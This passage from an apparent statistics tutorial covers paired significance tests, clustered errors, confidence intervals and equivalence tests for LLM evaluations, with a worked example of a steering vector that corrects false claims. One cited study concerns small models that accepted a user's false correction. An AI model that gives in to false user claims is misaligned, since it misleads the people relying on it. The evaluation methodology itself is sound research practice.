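Suppose a test has twelve splits of 20 false claims each, and the model corrects 18 claims in every split before the intervention. Afterwards it corrects 19 in eleven of the splits but only 2 in the twelfth, which covers medicine.

The eleven gains of one item occupy ranks 1 to 11, so each gets the average rank of 6. The loss of 16 items gets rank 12. The gains add up to 66 and the losses to 12. Of the 4,096 sign patterns, 68 have losses of 12 or less:

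- one with no losses,
- eleven with one of the small differences as a loss,
- 55 with two of them as losses, and
- one with only the large difference as a loss.

The two-sided p-value is 2 × 68/4,096 = 0.033, which counts as a significant improvement. But the overall correction rate fell from 90% to 87.9%, because the model gained 11 items and lost 16.

Medicine gets the highest rank, 12, whether the model loses 2 items on it or 18. Demšar counted this resistance to extreme results in the test's favor. It makes sense if a researcher wants to know what happens on most topics and suspects that the exception is a fluke. But a fall from 18 correct answers to 2 is not a fluke, and it may be the most important result in a safety test.

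The tests on the mean give very different results. The t-test gives *t* = −0.29 (p ≈ 0.77). The sign-flip test gives p = 1, because no pattern of signs brings the total closer to zero than the observed −5. R's Wilcoxon function can also report an estimate of the pseudomedian, which is the median of the averages of all pairs of differences. This estimate is +1 item per split, while the mean is −0.4. Listing all the split differences beside the p-value would make the problem obvious.

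### Pairs that are not independent

Researchers may be tempted to add pairs because of the minimum p-value. New topics provide legitimate pairs, but reusing the same items is much easier, and the test can't detect the reuse. Under Demšar's rule for comparing methods across data sets, the sample size is the number of data sets, however many times the researcher resampled each one.

Repeated runs are the simplest case. Suppose a researcher runs the invented example under five random seeds and enters all 30 pairs of split results into the test. If the model gives the same answers each time, every difference appears five times, and the p-value falls from 0.19 to about 0.0002 although the researcher has learned nothing new. Even when answers vary between seeds, the researcher should average over the seeds within each split and test the six averages.

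Bootstrap resamples, which are drawn with replacement from the same items, can make the p-value even more misleading. About 994 of 1,000 resamples of the 60 items would show an overall gain, since the mean gain is 2.5 standard errors above zero. A Wilcoxon test on those 1,000 differences would give a p-value with more than 100 zeros after the decimal point. The researcher could make it smaller still by taking more resamples, without testing any new items.

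#### Overlapping random splits

Random splits can share items without anyone intending it. Suppose a researcher draws *J* random splits of *m* items from a pool of *N*, returning the items to the pool after each draw. If the paired difference on a single item has variance σ², the mean on one split has variance σ²/*m*. Two splits have *m*²/*N* items in common on average, which gives their means a covariance of σ²/*N*. The average over all *J* splits then has variance

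σ²/*N* + (σ²/*m* − σ²/*N*)/*J*

The first term is the uncertainty from having only *N* items. Increasing the number of splits, *J*, shrinks only the second term. A test that treats the splits as independent accounts for only the second term, because an unusually favorable pool raises the results on all the splits together without changing the variation between them.

With 20 random splits of ten from the 60 invented items, the apparent standard error is 3.6 points and the real one is 8.1. For an intervention with no effect, a t-test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 36% of the time with 20 splits and about two thirds of the time with 100. A Wilcoxon test would have about the same false positive rates.

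The real variance is 1 + *Jm*/(*N* − *m*) times the apparent variance, which is a factor of five for the 20 splits. Nadeau and Bengio proposed a corrected t-test for resampled data that, as Demšar describes it, also adjusts the variance for the overlap between subsets. They designed it to compare learning algorithms, where each new split usually means training the model again. A fixed prompt or steering vector needs no retraining, so it is simpler to draw splits that don't overlap.

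Retraining a model for each split can make its scores dependent even when the test sets don't overlap. In the five folds used by Lee and colleagues, any two training sets shared three quarters of their comments, so the five scores of a fine-tuned model such as RoBERTa are not fully independent.

#### Grids of models, languages and data sets

A table of results by language and data set can supply dozens of pairs. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *No One Fits All*, trained a classifier to decide whether a model should answer a question in its original language or translate it into English first. They tested it on 28 combinations of data set and language, drawn from five data sets in up to ten languages, and ran a Wilcoxon test on the 28 paired accuracies. For DeepSeek-v3.1, the classifier was more accurate than always translating (p = 0.0009).

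The 28 pairs are not independent. Each language appears in up to five data sets, and some data sets contain the same questions in several languages. The published accuracies are detailed enough to repeat the test with fewer, larger units:

| Unit | Pairs | Result for the classifier | Two-sided p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language and data set combined | 28 | Better on most | 0.0009 |
| Language, averaged over data sets | 10 | 8 better, 1 equal, 1 slightly worse | about 0.01 |
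| Data set, averaged over languages | 5 | 5 better | 0.0625 |

Wu and colleagues' result remains significant if the claim is about other languages, though the p-value is about ten times as large. If the claim is about other data sets, the test can't reach significance with only five pairs, even though the classifier did better on all of them. The pairs in these two smaller tests aren't fully independent, because the languages share questions and the data sets share languages. All three tests also rely on a single trained classifier for this model.

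#### Shared prompt wording

Pairs can also be linked through the prompt. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) studies simulated surveys, in which a language model plays many shoppers and says whether each would be interested in a product. Because models are sensitive to wording, Helm and Priebe wrote each message in many paraphrases. They then applied the sign test and the Wilcoxon test with one paired difference per shopper.

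To measure false positives, they divided 50 paraphrases of a message about buying sneakers into two halves and compared the halves. Both halves described the same product, so every significant difference was a false positive. At a nominal level of 5%, the two tests found a significant difference more than 80% of the time in some configurations. Using more paraphrases, or more answers to each, raised the false positive rate.

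This happens because a persuasive paraphrase tends to raise interest among most of the shoppers. If one half contains slightly better wordings by luck, nearly every shopper's difference has the same sign. The test treats the 50 shoppers as independent evidence, even though the result may come from chance differences in wording.

Helm and Priebe's solution is to treat each paraphrase as the unit of analysis. They average over the shoppers for each paraphrase, then run a sign-flip test on those averages. Across ten models from the Mistral and Qwen families, this kept false positives at about the intended level or below. The test has the same minimum p-value as any other sign-flip test, so five paraphrases can't reach 0.05 if it goes through every sign pattern. For nearly every model, 20 paraphrases with five answers each gave much more power than five paraphrases with 20 answers each.

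The paper's formal proof is less convincing than its experiment. In the model as written, each paraphrase shifts the answers to both messages equally, and an equal shift would cancel in the paired difference. The sneaker experiment used different wordings on the two sides, so the shifts did not cancel. Using the same wording for a test question in both conditions therefore removes much of the problem, unless the intervention works better with some wordings than others.

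When the intervention is a prompt, the test result applies only to the wording tested. Suppose a researcher adds the sentence "Check the facts in the question first" and finds a gain on all six splits, which gives a p-value of 0.031. Another sentence with the same meaning might do nothing, and the researcher can't tell from the six splits because they all used the same sentence. To claim that instructions of this kind work, the researcher would need to test several wordings and treat each as one unit. An exact two-sided test needs at least six wordings to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

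## Testing individual items, and which level to test

The six split results in the invented example summarize 60 individual outcomes, which a test can use directly. This table sorts the items by their outcome in each condition.

| | Corrected after | Not corrected after | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected before | 16 | 5 (lost) | 21 |
| Not corrected before | 16 (gained) | 23 | 39 |
| Total | 32 | 28 | 60 |

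The rise from 21 corrected items to 32 depends only on the two cells where the outcome changed. The model gained 16 items and lost 5, for a net gain of 11. It corrected a different 16 items both times.

### The exact McNemar test

Let *g* be the chance that an item is a gain and *l* the chance that it is a loss. The average correction rate changes by *g* − *l*, so the null hypothesis of no change means that *g* = *l*. An item that changes is then equally likely to be a gain or a loss. If the items are independent, the number of losses among the 21 changed items has the same distribution as the number of heads in 21 tosses of a fair coin:

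P(*k* losses) = C(21, *k*) / 2²¹

There are C(21, *k*) ways to choose which *k* of the 21 items are the losses. For zero to five losses, the counts are 1, 21, 210, 1,330, 5,985 and 20,349, which add up to 27,896. Dividing by 2²¹ = 2,097,152 gives 0.0133, and doubling that to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of 0.027.

McNemar's original 1947 test uses an approximation. It compares (16 − 5)²/21 = 5.76 with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.016. A continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, raises the p-value to 0.029.

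None of these calculations uses the 39 unchanged items. A 600-item test set with the same 16 gains and 5 losses would give the same p-value, but the effect would be 1.8 points instead of 18.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use the exact test to check whether changing a model to run with less compute has made it worse. The test is one-sided because they look only for a decline. In one case, they stored part of a Llama model's working memory at lower numerical precision and compared its answers with the original model's on 25,282 questions. Accuracy fell by only 0.79 percentage points, but the p-value was 0.00002. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, while treating the two sets of scores as independent would have given about 0.44.

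The number of changed items is not by itself evidence of harm. In that comparison, 9.0% of outcomes changed. Another low-precision version of the same model changed 8.7%, but its losses and gains almost exactly balanced. Even running the original model a second time changed 1.3%.

Since unchanged items don't affect the test, Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions whose outcomes are unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining questions contained 86% of the changed outcomes for one compressed version and 89% for another. This shortcut suits compression, which mostly changes borderline answers, but it would be risky for a steering vector, which may be meant to correct the model's answers to false claims that it accepts every time.

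### The mid-p version

The exact test is usually too cautious because the number of losses must be a whole number, so only certain p-values are possible. With 21 changed items, five losses give a p-value of 0.027 and six give 0.078, so a test at the 5% level has an actual false-positive rate of 2.7%.

The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result. In the example, the probability of exactly five losses is 20,349/2,097,152 = 0.0097. Subtracting half of this from each tail lowers the two-sided p-value from 0.0266 to 0.017.

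This brings the false-positive rate closer to 5% on average, but can also push it above 5%. If five items change and all five are gains, the exact p-value is 0.0625 and the mid-p value is 0.031. The result is significant at the 5% level under mid-p, although five changes all go the same way 6.25% of the time by chance.

### Why Wilcoxon adds nothing on yes/no outcomes

A researcher could also run the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the 60 items. Each paired difference is +1, −1 or 0. Dropping the zeros leaves 21 differences of the same size, so each gets the average rank of 11. The ranks of the 5 losses add up to 5 × 11 = 55, and those of the 16 gains to 16 × 11 = 176.

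The rank sum of the losses is always 11 times the number of losses, so a pattern of signs is at least as lopsided as the observed one exactly when it has at most five losses or at most five gains. This is the same count as before, so the exact Wilcoxon test, the sign test and the exact McNemar test all give 0.027. Pratt's method of ranking the zeros doesn't change the p-value, since the 21 nonzero differences still share one rank.

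The approximate versions also match, with Wilcoxon's normal approximation (using the usual adjustment for ties) and McNemar's chi-square test both giving a p-value of 0.016. SciPy would use the normal approximation by default here. Its optional continuity correction only raises the p-value to 0.017, because the possible rank sums are 11 units apart.

### When it does add something

The Wilcoxon test is useful at the item level when some changes are larger than others, which happens when the model answers each item several times. Suppose it answers each false claim five times in each condition, and the correction rate changes on eight items. On six, it rises by 100, 80, 60, 60, 40 and 40 percentage points. On the other two, it falls by 20 points each, which is one answer out of five.

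With six gains and two losses, the sign test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.29. In the Wilcoxon test, the two losses are the smallest changes, so their rank sum is 3. Five of the 256 possible sign patterns have a loss rank sum of 3 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 10/256, or 0.039.

The same applies to graded scores, such as 0 for accepting the claim, 1 for partly challenging it and 2 for correcting it. The Wilcoxon test gives a change from 0 to 2 more weight than a change from 0 to 1. Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test for such scores, and advise against reducing them to pass or fail because this loses information.

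### A comparison by simulation

Arawjo compared these tests on simulated evaluations of up to 100 items, with yes/no outcomes, continuous scores from 0 to 1 or ratings from 1 to 5. Success rates ranged from 2% to 98%, and the correlation between the two conditions ranged from almost zero to 0.95. Some data sets had no true effect, and others had an effect of 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations, which is 10 or 20 percentage points for a rate near 50%. Each setting had 300 data sets.

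| Outcome | Test | False positives at the 5% level | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no | Exact McNemar | 1.0% | 28% |
| Yes/no | McNemar mid-p | 1.9% | 33% |
| Yes/no | Wilcoxon | 2.7% | 35% |
| Yes/no | Paired t-test | 2.8% | 37% |
| Continuous | Sign test | 3.2% | 44% |
| Continuous | Wilcoxon | 4.8% | 54% |
| Continuous | Paired t-test | 4.9% | 54% |
| Ratings 1–5 | Sign test | 2.5% | 41% |
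| Ratings 1–5 | Wilcoxon | 4.1% | 47% |
| Ratings 1–5 | Paired t-test | 4.7% | 49% |

On the yes/no data, an exact Wilcoxon test would have matched the exact McNemar test, as the sign test did. The figures differ, so the simulations almost certainly used the normal approximation. The Wilcoxon test's extra power on yes/no outcomes therefore comes from a less conservative calculation, not from ranking. On continuous scores, the sizes of the differences carry information, and the Wilcoxon test has about ten points more power than the sign test.

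The false-positive rates for yes/no outcomes were all below 5%, mainly because small tests often have few changed items. With fewer than six changed items, the exact test can't reach significance. As the test set grew from 20 to 100 items, the false-positive rate rose from 0.3% to 1.8% for the exact test and from 0.9% to 3.2% for the mid-p test.

Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and randomly swapped each item's two scores to create data with no effect. The tests ranked in the same order, with false-positive rates of 1.7% for exact McNemar, 3.2% for mid-p and 3.8% for Wilcoxon. The mid-p rate reached 8.7% in its worst setting, but with many settings and only 300 data sets in each, a test with a true rate of 5% could easily produce a maximum that high.

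For yes/no outcomes, the Wilcoxon test was slightly more powerful than mid-p, but Arawjo recommends mid-p because its results conflicted with the recommended confidence interval about significance only about a third as often, and because a reader may object to a Wilcoxon test on yes/no data. For continuous scores and ratings, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon test because it is a little more cautious than the t-test in small samples, doesn't assume a normal distribution and is familiar in many fields.

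The choice makes little difference in the invented example, where every version gives a p-value between 0.016 and 0.029. I am more worried about the assumption that the items are independent, which none of these simulations tested.

### Checking published p-values

Anyone can recompute a McNemar p-value from the numbers of gains and losses. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) planted false facts in a text and counted how often two types of model repeated them. Across 666 items, Pythia-2.8B alone repeated 90 falsehoods and Mamba-2.8B alone repeated 6. Applying the binomial formula to these 96 items gives the published p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰.

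The recalculation also shows that the p-value assumes the 666 items are independent, although they are 111 facts in six versions each. If all six versions of a fact always changed together, the 90 and 6 items would amount to 15 facts against 1, and the p-value would be about 0.0005. The difference between these two models is therefore significant even under this extreme assumption. The smallest pair of models had 152 changes in one direction and 111 in the other, with a published p-value of 0.014. A correlation of about 0.15 between versions of the same fact would be enough to make that result nonsignificant.

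When a paper gives only the two rates, the p-value still has limits. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues compare two methods that corrected 32.8% and 34.3% of the same 134 false claims, and report p = 0.12 from McNemar's test. These rates correspond to 44 and 46 items, a net difference of two. The p-value is lowest if only two items changed and both favored the same method:

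| Version of McNemar's test | Lowest possible two-sided p-value |
| --- | --- |
| Chi-square | 0.157 |
| Chi-square with continuity correction | 0.48 |
| Mid-p | 0.25 |
| Exact | 0.50 |

None of these can produce 0.12. A one-sided mid-p test could give 0.125, but only if the two methods had the same outcome on the other 132 items. If their successes were unrelated, about 60 items would differ and the p-value would be around 0.8. The paper's conclusion that the two methods don't differ significantly holds either way.

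The same reasoning can confirm a result. The steering vector corrected 78 of the 134 claims, against 46 for the better of those two methods. If the vector and that method corrected none of the same claims, their results would differ on 78 + 46 = 124 claims, and the p-value would be about 0.005. Any overlap would lower the p-value, so the difference is significant however much the two sets of corrected claims overlap.

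Readers can also check reported rates, because the number of corrected items must be a whole number. Chen and colleagues report that a fact-checking instruction corrected 20.5% of the 134 claims, but 27 claims would be 20.1% and 28 would be 20.9%. A few answers may have been missing, in which case the paired tests for this method used fewer than 134 items.

A correctly calculated p-value can still be meaningless. Steering raised Qwen3.5-9B's corrections from 0 to 78 with no losses, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²³, but the researchers had kept only items that the model failed on, so a loss was impossible.

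### Items or topics

In the invented example, the item-level test gives a p-value of 0.027 and applies to other false claims about the same six topics. The split-level test gives a p-value of 0.19 and applies to new topics.

If the intervention had no effect on any item and the model's answers were sampled separately, the item-level test would be valid even for items that share a topic, because each changed item would be equally likely to improve or worsen, independently of the others. But an intervention can help on some topics and hurt on others, with an average effect of zero over all topics. The six topics in the test may happen to include more of those it helps, and the item-level test doesn't account for this source of chance. If the intraclass correlation of the paired differences is 0.05, an item-level test at the 5% level would produce false positives for the claim about new topics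 about 10% of the time. At 0.2, it would do so about 24% of the time.

The case for testing individual items is strongest when the topics in the test are the only ones that matter. Item-level testing is also right when the splits are random parts of one collection, because the boundaries between them are then arbitrary. For a true effect of 18 points, it has about 66% power, compared with 40% for a t-test on the six splits.

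Testing at the split level is better for a claim about topics in general. An item-level p-value supports that claim only if the effect hardly varies between topics, and six topics are too few to check this. Researchers should choose the level when they choose the claim, before seeing either p-value.

Kübler and colleagues combine results from several benchmarks in three ways, which can also be applied to the six splits. With the direction reversed to look for gains, the one-sided p-values are:

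- 0.013 for the pooled test, which is an exact McNemar test on all 21 changed items. It is the most powerful when the effect is similar everywhere.
- 0.077 for a test of the single most significant split, which here is split 5. It simulates how large the best result would be by chance, and is the most powerful when only one topic is affected.
- 0.18 for Fisher's method, which combines a separate p-value from each split.

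They flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05, which can raise the false-positive rate to as much as 15%. All three tests check only whether the intervention had an effect on the topics in the test set, so none of them supports a claim about new topics.

### Clustered standard errors

Some methods keep the item-level data but allow for topics. The most common is the clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for questions that come in groups. It adds up the paired differences within each topic before measuring how much they vary. For splits of equal size,

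SE = √(Σ (*D* − *D̄*)²) / *N*

where *D* is the net gain on a split, *D̄* is the average net gain and *N* is the total number of items. In the example, the net gains are 4, 1, 3, 0, 4 and −1, with an average of 1.83. Their squared distances from the average add up to 22.8, so the standard error is √22.8/60, or 8.0 points.

This is too small on average, because the six net gains are closer to their own mean than to the true mean. Multiplying by √(6/5) corrects for this and gives 8.7 points, exactly the standard error from the t-test on six splits. When the splits are the same size, a properly corrected clustered standard error therefore gives no information beyond the split-level t-test.

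The last column in this table assumes that the split results are normally distributed and that the true average effect over topics is zero.

| Method | Standard error | p-value | False positives at the 5% level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items treated as independent | 7.3 points | 0.012 | Depends on the correlation |
| Clustered, uncorrected | 8.0 | 0.021 | 13% |
| Clustered, corrected | 8.7 | 0.036 | 11% |
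| Clustered, corrected, *t* distribution | 8.7 | 0.09 | 5% |

The *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom makes the biggest difference, because it allows for the uncertainty in a standard error estimated from six numbers. Software that reports a clustered standard error with a normal p-value would show this result as significant.

### Resampling whole topics

A cluster bootstrap draws whole topics with replacement, recalculates the effect each time and uses the spread of the results to estimate the uncertainty. It has the same weakness when there are few topics. Qiu measured how often its 95% intervals contained the true score on two benchmarks, holding the number of problems constant.

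| Benchmark | Sources × problems from each | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM-Symbolic | 50 × 2 | 97% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 20 × 5 | 93% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 10 × 10 | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 8 × 5 | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 × 10 | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2 × 20 | 53% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 × 40 | 0% |

With ten templates, 85% is still much better than the 51% for ordinary intervals. The interval has zero width when there is only one project, because every resample contains the same tasks. The GSM-Symbolic figures may be slightly pessimistic for a test with the same number of topics, because Qiu divided the templates among three difficulty levels, leaving only a few to resample in each.

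Qiu notes that more refined corrections help but still depend on the clusters in the sample. The alternative is to estimate the intraclass correlation from other data and widen the ordinary interval accordingly. This brought coverage to 93–98% on both benchmarks, even with tasks from a single project.

In the invented example, the conclusion would depend on the outside estimate of the correlation. A correlation of 0.05 gives a standard error of 8.7 points and a p-value of 0.036, while a correlation of 0.2 gives a standard error of 12.2 points and a p-value of 0.13. The estimate also has to be for the paired differences, since the correlation for plain correction rates may be quite different.

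### Clustered signed-rank tests and hierarchical models

Rosner, Glynn and Lee published a signed-rank test for clustered data in 2006. It ranks the differences across all items, then adds up the signed ranks within each cluster and treats these totals as the independent units. This is useful for graded scores, where it keeps information about the size of each item's change.

On yes/no outcomes every rank is the same, so each split's total is its net gain multiplied by 11. The normal approximation gives *z* = 11/√43 = 1.68 and a p-value of 0.09, where 11 is the total net gain and 43 is the sum of the squared net gains. An exact version would flip the signs of whole splits, which makes it the same as the sign-flip test on the split results. It is still limited to 32 sign patterns, even with item-level data, and its p-value is again 0.19.

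A hierarchical model describes each answer with an overall correction rate, adjustments for the topic and the item, an average effect of the intervention, and a topic-specific deviation from that effect. It can handle splits of unequal size and repeated answers in one analysis. The topic-specific deviation is essential for a claim about new topics. If topics can differ only in their baseline rate, the model assumes the same effect in every topic, and its p-value will be close to the item-level one.

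Six topics provide very little information about how much the effect varies between topics. In the example, the best estimate of the standard deviation between topics is about 12 points, but zero is also plausible. If the software estimates zero, the model again behaves like an item-level test. Arawjo notes that such models are hard to fit to small samples. A Bayesian version avoids an estimate of exactly zero by starting from a range of plausible values for the variation. With six topics, the result depends heavily on that range, so the researcher should report how the conclusion changes under a wider or narrower one.

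## Reporting the effect, the spread and the uncertainty

Readers need an interval around the 18-point estimate in the invented example to see how large the effect might be, because the p-values (0.027 by item and 0.19 by split) do not show this. Like the p-values, the intervals are separate for items and splits.

### Two intervals for the same effect

The Bonett-Price interval, named after its two inventors, is designed for paired yes/no outcomes. It adds one imaginary gain and one imaginary loss to the data, then uses the normal approximation. With *g* gains and *l* losses among *n* items,

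*g*′ = (*g* + 1)/(*n* + 2) and *l*′ = (*l* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

interval = (*g*′ − *l*′) ± 1.96 × √((*g*′ + *l*′ − (*g*′ − *l*′)²)/(*n* + 2))

In the example, *g*′ is 17/62, or 27.4%, and *l*′ is 6/62, or 9.7%. The center of the interval is 17.7 points, slightly below the observed 18.3 because the imaginary items pull it toward zero. The standard error is 7.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 32 points.

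A t-interval over the splits uses the standard error from the split-level t-test, 8.7 points. With five degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.57 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from about −4 to 41 points.

The item interval accounts for the choice of claims on these six topics, while the split interval also accounts for the choice of topics. The split interval is 45 points wide, compared with 29 for the item interval. Its standard error is only 18% larger, but the multiplier applied to that error is 31% larger because there are only six splits.

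A fair summary gives both intervals and what each one covers:

> With the intervention, the model corrected 32 of 60 false claims, up from 21 without it (+18 points). The 95% interval for the gain is 3 to 32 points for other claims on these six topics, and −4 to 41 points for the average over new topics.

The second half of this summary assumes the researcher drew the six topics at random from the topics that matter. If the researcher picked them because false claims about them were easy to write, no formula can correct for that choice.

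The split interval is for an average over topics, and a single topic could turn out very differently. The 95% range for the measured result on one new split of ten items is about −41 to 78 points. That range includes the noise from having only ten items, so the true effects on individual topics probably vary much less.

The spread between splits needs its own number. In the example, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 21 points, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 18. Reporting the result as "18 ± 21" would be ambiguous, because the 21 could be a standard deviation, a standard error (8.7 here) or half the width of a 95% interval (22 here). With six splits, the standard deviation and the half-width are always within about 5% of each other, so a reader couldn't tell from the number's size which of the two the researcher meant.

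### The dispute over intervals

Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent values are approximately normal. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, using clustered standard errors where needed. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for ordinary averages because the theorem already applies when there are many questions.

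*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* rejects intervals based on the central limit theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred items and proposes Bayesian ones. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, the range of values considered plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. In simulations of a single model with 100 items, 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. In simulations of paired comparisons, intervals from the theorem and from the bootstrap did much worse than that on the smallest tests, while the Bayesian interval came close to its target level.

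These simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian intervals because they drew the true accuracies from a uniform distribution, which is also the prior that those intervals assume. When the distribution matches the prior, a 95% Bayesian interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average, by construction. The paper also includes simulations in which the distribution and the prior differ, and there the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than those based on the theorem.

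Arawjo independently tested the Bayesian method for paired data and prefers the Bonett-Price interval. For paired yes/no outcomes, the table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true difference. The real data are small samples from large benchmarks.

| Interval | Simulated, 15 items | Simulated, 50 | Simulated, 100 | Worst simulated or real setting | Real, 15 items | Real, 50 | Real, 100 |
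| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonett-Price | 99.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% | above 90% | 98.2% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Bayesian, paired | 98.6% | 97.3% | 95.7% | 89.0% (simulated) | 97.1% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 62.9% | 82.8% | 88.6% | 1.0% (simulated) | 83.0% | 93.5% | 95.5% |

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items. They fail worst when few items change. If no item changed, none changes in any resample either, so the interval has zero width. Arawjo's simulations deliberately included many such extreme cases. On the real data, the ordinary bootstrap was close to its target from about 80 items, so the warning matters most for smaller tests.

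The choice between Bonett-Price and the Bayesian interval is much closer. In the simulations, Bonett-Price gave fewer false positives (1.2% against 2.3%) but also detected fewer real effects (20% against 24%). Either is reasonable for 60 items, and Bonett-Price has the advantage that a reader can check it with a pocket calculator.

A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that the intervention helps, which a p-value can't. In the example, that probability is 99% if every combination of shares for the four possible outcomes (gained, lost, corrected both times, corrected neither time) is equally plausible beforehand. Like the item-level test, this result applies only to these six topics.

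The dispute hardly matters for the pooled result. The normal approximation without imaginary items gives 4 to 33 points, Bonett-Price gives 3 to 32, and the simple Bayesian analysis gives 3 to 31. The choice between items and topics as the unit of analysis matters far more. Miller's clustered standard error with the usual 1.96 gives 3 to 34 points, which excludes zero, while the t-interval on the same six topics includes it.

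The interval method matters more on a single split. In split 5, the model gained four items and lost none. The normal approximation gives an interval of 10 to 70 points, which appears to show a clear improvement, but the exact p-value is 0.125. The Bonett-Price interval is −2 to 69 points, which includes zero, consistent with the exact test.

For a single rate, such as the 35% before the intervention, the two later papers both recommend the Wilson interval, which is found by solving for the true rates compatible with the observed one. In Arawjo's simulations with 15 items, it contained the true rate 95.6% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the normal approximation.

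### Overlapping intervals

Papers often show a separate interval for each condition, and readers check whether the intervals overlap. In the example, the Wilson interval is 24% to 48% before the intervention and 41% to 65% after it. These overlap by about seven percentage points, but the interval for the paired difference excludes zero.

Requiring two separate intervals not to overlap is too strict a test for a difference. They fail to overlap only if the difference is larger than the sum of their half-widths, but the two estimates are unlikely to be wrong by the full amount in opposite directions at once. The standard error of a difference between independent rates is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is always smaller than SE₁ + SE₂. Pairing usually reduces it further.

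| Criterion in the example | Difference needed |
| --- | --- |
| Separate intervals do not overlap | 25 points |
| Unpaired interval for the difference excludes zero | 17 |
| Paired interval for the difference excludes zero | 14 |

The same thing happens with large tests. In Miller's invented example, two models score 65.5% and 63.0% on 5,000 math questions, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Their separate intervals overlap slightly, at around 64%, but the paired interval for the difference is 1.2 to 3.8 points.

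If the separate confidence intervals for the two conditions do not overlap, the difference is significant, provided the intervals are valid for the claim. If they overlap, the reader needs the interval for the difference. Miller therefore recommends publishing paired differences with their standard errors, confidence intervals and correlations. For yes/no outcomes, it is even better to report how many items changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, because readers can calculate all of these statistics from those counts and the two overall rates.

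### When a result is not significant

The measured effect in split 4 was zero, but the Bonett-Price interval runs from −33 to 33 points, so a researcher could not conclude that the intervention does not work on topic 4. The split-level result for the whole test does not rule out an effect either, since its interval includes both zero and an improvement of 40 points.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, report a null result more carefully. They gave 12 models engineering problems, some of them physically impossible, and tested whether the numbers in a problem could be used to tell the possible ones from the impossible ones. None of their tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They report finding no consistent shortcut and add that the sample size limited what the tests could detect.

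#### Equivalence tests

To show that an effect is negligible, a researcher has to define negligible. An equivalence test needs a margin, such as 10 points in either direction, which the researcher fixes before seeing the results. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests:

- one tests the hypothesis that the true effect is −10 points or lower, and
- the other tests the hypothesis that it is +10 points or higher.

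If both tests reject their hypotheses at the 5% level, the researcher concludes that the effect lies within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −10 and +10. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on one side.

An equivalence test is useful for checking side effects. Suppose the researcher in the example also tests 60 true claims, to see whether the intervention makes the model object to them. Before the intervention, the model wrongly objects to one. Afterwards it accepts that one but objects to two others. The difference is 1.7 points, with a 90% Bonett-Price interval from −4 to 8 points. The result passes the equivalence test with a margin of 10 points but fails with a margin of 5. If only an increase in false alarms matters, it is enough to test whether the increase is smaller than the margin, which is called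 a non-inferiority test.

Equivalence can take many items to show. If the true effect is zero and a share *d* of the items change, 80% power requires about

*n* = 8.6 × *d* / margin²

With a margin of 10 points, showing that there is no effect takes about 40 items if 5% of them change, but about 300 if 35% change, as in the example. A test set large enough to detect an 18-point improvement is therefore usually too small to show that there is no effect.

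The choice of equivalence margin can change the conclusion. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) studied small models that had accepted a user's false correction. One analysis of 167 conversations compared keeping the model's own false answer in the conversation to replacing it with an unverified quotation. The results supported equivalence within the planned margin of 10 points, but not within 7.5 or 5 points.

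Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, used wide margins. They had GPT-4o review 508 conference papers before and after they damaged the text, for example by exaggerating the papers' novelty or removing details of the methods. For scores on a scale from 1 to 4, their margin was 0.5 points, or a sixth of the range. A sixth of the range of a correction rate would be about 17 percentage points, so almost the whole effect in the invented example would count as negligible.

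Li and colleagues also ran the equivalence test only when a Wilcoxon test found no significant difference. Removing details of the methods significantly lowered the score for presentation, which they treat as a failure of the reviewing model. But the average drop rounds to 0.00 points, and with 508 papers it would almost certainly have passed the equivalence test. An effect can be both statistically significant and negligible, so it is better to run both tests regardless of the first result.

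### Correcting for many comparisons

A researcher who runs three independent tests at the 5% level on useless interventions has a 14% chance of at least one false positive. With 20 tests, the chance is 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's procedure, published in 1979, gives the same protection and is never less powerful:

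1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on.
3. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, raise it to match.

Suppose the intervention in the invented example is a prompt, and the researcher also tries a second prompt, which makes the model worse. With the second prompt, the model gains two items and loses ten. The researcher compares all three conditions with one another using exact McNemar tests. (The p-value for the two prompts assumes that they changed different items.)

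| Comparison | p-value | Multiplier | Product | Holm-corrected p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
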